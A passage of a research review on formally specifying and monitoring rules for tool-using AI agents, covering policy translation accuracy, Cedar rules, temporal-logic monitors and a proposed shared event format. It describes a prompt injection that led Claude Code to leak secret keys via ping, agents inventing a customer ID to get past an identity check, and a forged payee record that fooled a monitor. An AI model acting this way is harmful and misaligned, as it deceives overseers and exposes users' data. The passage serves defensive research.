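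Zuo and colleagues judged an answer by turning it and the reference solution into graphs, adding any goal facts that were implied but not written down, and checking whether the graphs matched. This is much stricter than running a planner. If the description asks for block A on top of block B and the model writes the reverse, the file is valid and a planner will find a plan, but the plan will build the wrong tower. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid and 94.4% were solvable.

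However, a large share of the errors had little to do with misreading the English. The models kept declaring types for objects in domains that don't use types, probably because other published versions of those domains do. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The task also involved no safety rules. The figure is evidence that a file can pass every routine check and still be wrong, but it is a poor estimate of how often a current model would get a refund policy wrong.

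Newer results vary widely:

- Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-4.1-mini up to three attempts with feedback. On Planetarium problems, 26.7% of its final answers were correct, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On another benchmark with the same three domains, it reached 84.2% without an example.
- Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video-game testers had written informally. All of them were right more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%.
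- *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark that only tests whether the resulting plans work. It makes no claim about semantic equivalence, because its descriptions allow several valid encodings.

The gap between 26.7% and 84.2% probably comes mostly from how the English descriptions are worded. The easier benchmark generates its descriptions from the PDDL files with templates, so the text follows the structure of the answer. Many Planetarium descriptions are abstract, such as an instruction to turn each stack of blocks upside down. Balyo and Chrpa's task was narrower still, since the models wrote only the goal. Company policies are usually closer to the abstract descriptions. Rosa and colleagues also ran stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and saw the same pattern, in which files often passed the routine checks but matched the reference less reliably.

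Those routine checks included a second language model that compared each file with the description. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, which is close to chance, though the sample is small. In the other 11, the model had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

### From a hospital policy to Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a 2026 pipeline that relies on a similar judge. Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy. Cedar's tools then reject drafts with syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and another language model judges whether the rules match the text. This model can catch valid rules that mean the wrong thing, which Cedar's exact checks can't, but it can make mistakes.

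The test used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with patient records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so an earlier research team had written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. The pipeline automatically covered more of the policy than the hand-coded rules did. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many contained a call that the Cedar rules would block. Among runs where the hand-coded rules had already been active, 55.7% of ordinary runs and 85.7% of adversarial ones contained such a call.

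These numbers measure how much the rules block, but not whether they block the right things. Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before it writes. Both are sensible, but the runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again. A rule set that refused every write would have scored slightly higher. The researchers set out to test coverage and did not test whether an agent could still do its job.

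The written policy also wasn't enough for a fair comparison, because the earlier team's server enforced many details missing from it, such as which codes a prescription must contain. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed these details from the server's code into Cedar. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, 14 came from the code.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that a translation from English into a formal policy is correct if both versions allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because English is ambiguous. For example, whether "Do not share sensitive data" rules out a particular email depends on the definition of "sensitive", which the policy text seldom includes.

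### The verifier tax

Even a correct rule may leave the agent unable to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark used for Soteria. The enforcement system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they often tried another unsafe action, such as making up a customer's ID to get past an identity check. The system blocked many of these attempts too, leaving the task unfinished.

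The two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are small and might have completed few tasks safely in any case. GPT-OSS-20B also had at most 15 turns and GLM-4-9B at most 30, and repeated attempts at a blocked action used up turns.

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence with an adapted version of GRADE, a system from medicine. A claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each kind of weakness. The verifier tax drops three levels to "Very Low", the bottom grade, because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain with no confidence intervals. "Very Low" means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the estimate. The PDDL figure gets the same grade, as do seven of the review's nine main claims.

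Soteria's results suggest that guardrails can lower an agent's success rate, but that the effect depends on what happens after a call is blocked. Adding AgentSpec, which blocks calls without offering a plan, lowered the success rate in nine of the twelve combinations in the table and raised it in three. Most of the drops were small, and on Toolathlon each amounts to a single task. Soteria also blocks calls, but its agents have a plan to return to, and their success rate was higher than with no guardrail in all twelve combinations. Agent-C, another system in the review, makes the model generate a permitted call in place of the forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%.

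Guardrails can still lower the task completion rate, even with a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without guardrails, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%.

For agents, incompatible formats don't look like the main barrier. A common format would have saved He and colleagues from rewriting their rules for AgentSpec and might have made the comparison with it fairer. They would still have spent hours reading policies and correcting formulas, and a blocked agent would still have needed another way to finish its task. The evidence for these other obstacles is also weak, so their size is uncertain. A shared format would help most once somebody has checked the formulas. The 98 formulas that He and colleagues wrote can be reused for any task in the same domain, but a team with a different monitor has to translate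 them first.

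## What a common specification layer for agents would need

A common specification layer would be a shared language for properties of agents, the events those properties mention and the assumptions behind them. Monitors, model checkers and planners could all read it, so teams with different tools could reuse each other's rules without translating them. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) argues that AI oversight lacks such a layer. It observes that "constitutions", "policies", "invariants" and "specs" are overlapping terms, and that two teams describing the same constraint often use different ones. The paper leaves a structured survey to a later paper, so its evidence is informal, but the formats for agent rules fit its description well.

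### What the existing formats offer

| Format | What it carries | Who writes it | Formal meaning | Witnesses | Benchmarks | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB | Logical formulas | Mostly programs | Yes, in mathematical English | Satisfying values, no common proof format | 495,180 problems | Most current solvers |
| PDDL family | Planning problems | People | Yes, varies by version | Plans, or sample runs if chance is involved | Competition problems | Almost all classical planners |
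| JANI and UMB | Probabilistic models | Programs | Yes | No common format for policies | 72 models at launch | A few tools; people still write PRISM |
| BTOR2 | Circuits | Programs | Yes, borrowed from SMT-LIB | Error traces, few proofs | 20,532 tasks in the 2025 pool | Many hardware model checkers |
| MoXI | Transition systems | Mostly programs | Yes | Error traces, proof format open | 453 tasks in a 2025 comparison | Five tools listed |
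| SpaceEx format | Hybrid automata | Engineers | Yes, but the field disagrees on semantics | No common format | Some ARCH-COMP problems | A few tools |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | Questions about neural networks | Mostly programs | Yes, machine-checked, but ONNX has none | Counterexamples, no proof format | 3,618 problems in 2026 | VNN-COMP since 2026 |
| Dogwood | Rules about tool calls and their history | Developers, security teams | Yes, a temporal logic | No common format | No shared set | One vendor |
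| Agent Control Specification | Rules, interception points, verdicts | Security teams | Partly; the host defines the history | No common format | Test cases for two kits | Public preview |

A precise definition doesn't seem to be enough to get a format adopted. Developers of other tools didn't adopt CIF, the hybrid-systems format, even though it had a formal semantics, while a whole field used VNN-LIB 1.0 without a grammar. Competitions may help adoption, since SMT-LIB, PDDL, BTOR2 and VNN-LIB each had one and MoXI and the agent formats have none. But this is a small sample, and the designers' standing in their fields may explain part of the success.

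### One rule and two traces

A rule that many companies might want makes the other requirements easier to see: after reading a confidential document, an agent may email outsiders only if an approval came after the last such reading. In temporal logic:

```
always ( send  implies  ( no read so far
                          or  (not read) since approve ) )
```

Here `read` means reading a confidential document and `send` means emailing somebody outside the company. "Not read since approve" is true if an approval has occurred and no reading has come after it. On two short traces, the rule works out like this:

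| Trace | Event | No reading so far | No reading since an approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | no | no | |
| 1 | approve | no | yes | |
| 1 | send | no | yes | allowed |
| 2 | read | no | no | |
| 2 | approve | no | yes | |
| 2 | read | no | no | |
| 2 | send | no | no | refused |

A program can enforce this rule with one bit of memory. The bit starts as "clear", a reading sets it to "not clear", and an approval sets it back to "clear". The program allows a send only while the bit is "clear". Almost all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a reading, an approval or a send.

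### What counts as a reading, a sending or an approval

A gateway handles calls with names like `files_get` and `post_message`, so someone has to decide which calls count as reading and which as sending. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much depends on that decision. They replayed recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, the logic behind Dogwood. Each of their five general rules required earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money.

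One of the benchmarks, STAC, has 483 attacks built from chains of tool calls that each look harmless. MonPoly flagged 347 of them. A version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness flagged the same 347, and so did DejaVu, an independently written monitor that works differently. But when Kekatos and colleagues tried four ways of mapping tool names to event types, the share of attacks flagged ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%. Their original mapping also had a bug on another benchmark, AgentDojo. It treated any tool name containing "ack", short for "acknowledge", as an approval, so it also counted names containing "slack".

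A shared vocabulary would let the tool's developer declare its event type once. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before and after, and a trust domain. The nine-field event in OpenAgentFlow, from Chen and colleagues, includes much of the same information but has no dedicated field for approvals or for the state before and after. An implementer could put both into its "additional context" field, but two implementers would probably do so differently.

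The vocabulary also has to cover indirect ways of sending data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for human approval before running many network commands but not `ping`. A prompt hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and `ping` an address that contained them. The internet's address-lookup system then passed the keys to the attacker's server. The email rule would have allowed this unless somebody had classified `ping` as a way to send data out.

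### Order, overlap and data

The formula doesn't account for the time a tool call takes. Suppose the agent requests a confidential document, and a person approves an email before the file arrives. If `read` means the request, the approval came afterwards and the agent may send the email. If `read` means the response, the approval came too early and the gateway blocks the email. Using the response is safer here, because the person approved the email before the agent had the text. Counting requests was safer for the transfer cap, so a format can't use the same event for every rule. It has to record both events and require the author of each rule to choose one.

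Events with the same timestamp cause a subtler problem. The rule "Refuse a send if there has been no approval since a reading" is equivalent to the original as long as events come one at a time. Suppose a log records a reading and an approval at the same instant, followed by a send. The original rule allows the send because no reading came after the approval, but the reworded rule refuses it because no approval came after the reading. The format must either put all events in a single order or define what happens when they coincide.

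The rule also needs data. As written, an approval for a lunch invitation clears the agent to email the sales forecast. Adding a variable for the message fixes this:

```
always, for every message m:
  send(m)  implies  ( no read so far
                      or  (not read) since approve(m) )
```

One bit is no longer enough, since the monitor has to remember which messages have a valid approval.

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much such data helps. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule against transfers to payees absent from the account's records caught 70.0% and flagged 6 of the 25. These samples are small, but the improvement was clear when the researchers pooled harmless runs from many models.

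### Assumptions about the outside world

A monitor may receive an incomplete or scrambled record. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define a logic for asking which properties survive which faults. Their four faults are events that the channel repeats, loses, swaps with a neighbour or corrupts. (Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, they note, sometimes arrive out of order.) The email rule fares differently with each:

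- Repeating an event does no harm, because setting the bit twice has the same effect as setting it once. A transfer cap would count the same transfer twice.
- Losing an approval blocks a legitimate email. Losing a reading lets a forbidden one through.
- In trace 2, swapping the approval with the reading after it gives read, read, approve, send, which the monitor allows.
- Corruption can turn a reading into anything else, so the rule can't survive it.

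A specification should therefore list its assumptions about the record. *μACP (2026)*, a formal model of communication between agents, assumes that the network may lose, duplicate or delay messages but never delivers one that wasn't sent, and that fewer than half of the agents fail. A monitor that received reports of readings over such a network couldn't reliably enforce the email rule, so it would have to run where the readings happen.

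The specification should also cover deliberate interference. Kumar and Jha include a `threat_model` block in each of their examples. The block for a travel-booking agent covers search results that may contain injected instructions and requires the budget limit to hold regardless.

An attacker can also target the record itself. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text available in each flagged banking run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker as a payee. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of those runs. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came back in reply to a lookup the agent had made. The attack then failed every time, and the rule caught as many of the original attacks as before. Without the added line, the rule gave the same results before and after the fix, so a benchmark with no attack on the record could not have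 revealed the difference. The fix doesn't help if the attacker controls the lookup tool.

### What a monitor, a model checker and a planner would add

A runtime monitor needs the least beyond the rule itself, because it checks what the system does and doesn't need a complete model of what the system could do. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) uses this difference to define the field. For the email rule, the monitor needs a way to intercept each email before it is sent, a trustworthy record of readings and approvals, and an instruction for what to do after a refusal.

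A model checker needs a model of the agent and everything around it. The simplest model lets the agent do anything at any time, and the checker immediately returns the counterexample "read, send". If the model also includes a gateway that enforces the rule, the property holds for every possible agent, but only because the gateway blocks every violation. The useful results come from modelling the surroundings in more detail. Suppose there are two agents, and the gateway keeps a separate bit for each to record whether it has read the forecast. The forecast can then leak even though both agents follow the rule, because one can read it and pass a summary to the other, which has read nothing and may email the summary to anybody.

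Several groups have begun to write such models. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) model a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and assigns them to tools and other agents. A second model follows each sub-task from creation to completion or failure. They state 30 properties in temporal logic, such as "a sub-task starts only when everything it depends on has finished". They argue that current protocols lack a common meaning. MCP treats tools as trusted, while Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for delegating tasks between agents, must handle agents that may be untrustworthy.

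*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the protocols' documents. It extracts 37 requirements from eight MCP documents, records whether each is mandatory, recommended or optional, and builds models in TLA+, a language for describing state machines. Each step in a model belongs to the protocol, the environment or an adversary, so a counterexample shows whether the violation required an attack. In five models that combined protocols, the checker found violations of 20 of the 21 properties. For example, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go through another that doesn't require it.

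Those 20 violations are limited evidence of flaws in the protocols. Zheng and Zhang chose the properties, many of which no protocol guarantees, and they call their findings preliminary. Their models also have only two or three agents. But a common layer could copy how they sort their findings, with separate categories for errors in the model and for cases where the documents are too ambiguous to tell.

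A planner needs a goal and a description of what each action does. The email rule becomes a precondition on `send` that the bit is "clear". If the goal is only "the client has an email", the best plan is to send one without reading anything, so the goal has to mention the forecast. The planner also needs a model of how the approver behaves. If that model gives each request for approval an independent 50% chance of success, the best policy is to keep asking, and at least one of five requests succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, about 97%. The rule permits this because it requires an approval and has no condition about earlier refusals. An agent shouldn't keep asking until people give in, so either the rule or the model has to make a refusal final.

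Tool contracts, such as those in Soteria, can supply part of the planner's model. Soteria also checks these contracts during the run and stops the agent if a tool's result breaks its contract. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec) (2025)* could supply another part. It is a configuration language that describes agents and workflows independently of any framework, with common rules for how they execute. The language model's choices would still be unspecified, so a checker would have to consider every possible one.

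### Properties that depend on a classifier

Deciding whether a document is "confidential" can also require judgement. Some documents carry a label, but a classifier has to decide for the others, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) separates such judgements from the formal check. A language model labels each step of a run with simple facts, such as "the agent greeted the customer warmly", and an ordinary algorithm checks the temporal formula against the labels. Even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models that judged whole runs on their own. The frontier models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew.

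Temporal rules work well when the difficulty is in the order of events. "Never deceive the user" has almost no temporal structure. It becomes "always not deceptive", which leaves the classifier to detect the deception. Honesty also depends on what the system had reason to believe, which a record of tool calls doesn't contain. Harm in text poses a similar problem. On R-Judge, a benchmark where much of the harm is in what the agent writes, the general rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired on 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, a small difference.

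A format can't make the classifier better, but it can keep a guess from looking like a fact. An event could record where its label came from:

```
{ "event": "read", "document": "q3-forecast",
  "confidential": { "value": "unknown", "score": 0.62,
                    "source": "doc-classifier 4.1" } }
```

The monitor then needs a third verdict, "unknown". Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, show how to handle missing or imprecise inputs by leaving them as unknowns in a formula and solving it as the run continues. This method often still gives a definite answer for the email rule. If the agent reads the forecast, gets an approval and sends the email, the rule allows it whether or not the forecast is confidential. If the agent sends the email without an approval, the verdict depends on the label, and the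 gateway can ask a person. A stated assumption can also help. For example, if nothing in the `press-releases` folder is confidential, the monitor doesn't need a classifier for those files.

The format should also record the classifier's error rates and the data used to measure them. Small error rates add up when a rule depends on the agent's history. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary documents and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 of them has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of needing approval unnecessarily. The measured rates hold only for documents like those in the test. Someone who writes a document to fool the classifier can make it fail far more often.

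### Witnesses, conformance tests and a benchmark set

A refusal should come with evidence that another program can check. For trace 2, the evidence is the last reading, the attempted send and the complete record between them, which is needed to check that there was no approval in between. For an allowed email, it is the approval's ID and the record after the approval, which is needed to check that no reading followed. Kumar and Jha add that each decision should include the version of the rule that produced it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the rule was wrong or the program misapplied it. "Safe" verdicts from model checkers would need a proof format, which most of the formats in the table also lack.

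Conformance tests would show whether two implementations give a rule the same meaning. They could start with the cases above: an approval during a reading, two events at the same instant, a missing label, and an approval for a different message. The expected answers could come from a machine-checked definition like VNN-LIB's. A model checker can also supply tests. Zheng and Zhang turn its counterexamples into sequences of real calls, and have so far run 42 such tests on existing software to check whether weaknesses in the model also exist in the software.

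Supporting a rule like this one wouldn't improve results on the existing benchmarks for agent security, because they contain almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs. Each run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that requires approval for risky actions therefore flags every one. Together, the five general rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. The three security benchmarks they examined also lack real timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines.

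Approvals aren't inherently hard to record. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to get confirmation before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs include the user's permission before the change. τ-bench has no attacks, but Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with the attacks in AgentDojo, which would be a sensible basis for a competition. The combined benchmark should also include attacks on the approval record itself, and it should count finished tasks so that a monitor can't win by refusing every action.

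### One language, a small core or several linked formats

A single general language could describe the agent, its neural network, the robot it controls and the odds of failure in one file with one semantics. But few tools might support it, since LOTOS and CIF each ended up with essentially one toolset.

Linking several formats avoids this. *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2 (2026)*, about a long-lived language and toolset for modeling communicating processes, argues that translating a new field's language into that of an existing model checker is more efficient than building a new checker. Designing the language is fairly easy, but building a checker for it has become too expensive. However, a translation can preserve a model's meaning and still lose the structure that made it solvable. Properties and models in separate files can also become inconsistent, as they can with UMB.

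The third option is a small core with optional extensions, like the logics of SMT-LIB. A tool would declare which extensions it supports, such as sums, deadlines or probabilities, and would have to reject any rule that uses others. A tool that instead skips what it doesn't support can leave a safety rule unenforced, as pyRDDLGym did with a block of constraints. The risk is that nobody writes the extensions people need. A2A gained an extension mechanism in May 2026, but according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols (2026)*, none of its four official example extensions addresses governance.

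The best fit for agents is probably a core with links to other specification languages. The core would cover events, their order, the data they carry and approvals. Approvals belong there because many agent rules depend on them, and A2A's history suggests that an extension for them might never appear. Probabilities could stay in JANI and questions about neural networks in VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB already shows how to make such a link by listing exactly what a network format must supply. If agent developers needed only the core, they could support it without learning four other fields.

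### The case for waiting

There are good reasons not to standardise yet. Agent protocols change so quickly that Zheng and Zhang tell readers to treat their results as evidence about particular versions. Microsoft's specification split into two versions while still in preview. Agents may also stop making a separate tool call for each action. If an agent instead writes a program that sends 500 emails, a vocabulary for describing single calls could be unsuitable, and standardising that vocabulary would make it harder to replace.

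The history of agent communication partly supports this view. An older standard, FIPA ACL, gave every type of message a formal meaning in modal logic. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI (2025)* describes MCP and A2A as instead letting a language model interpret a tool's meaning, in exchange for simple web transport and easy discovery. Zheng and Zhang report that MCP's software kits now have more than 97 million downloads a month, so developers evidently didn't need formal semantics to start building.

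But waiting also has drawbacks. JANI came too late to displace PRISM, and agent platforms are acquiring customers and rule sets now, with each new rule making a later change harder.

The case for waiting is also much stronger for a common rule language than for a common record of events. Nobody knows yet which operators agent rules will need, and designers can find out by trying competing languages, provided that they all read the same events. A common record takes less work. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the software running an agent already has all twelve of their fields when it calls a tool. Designers can replace a badly chosen field in the next version, but nobody can add approvals to logs that never recorded them.
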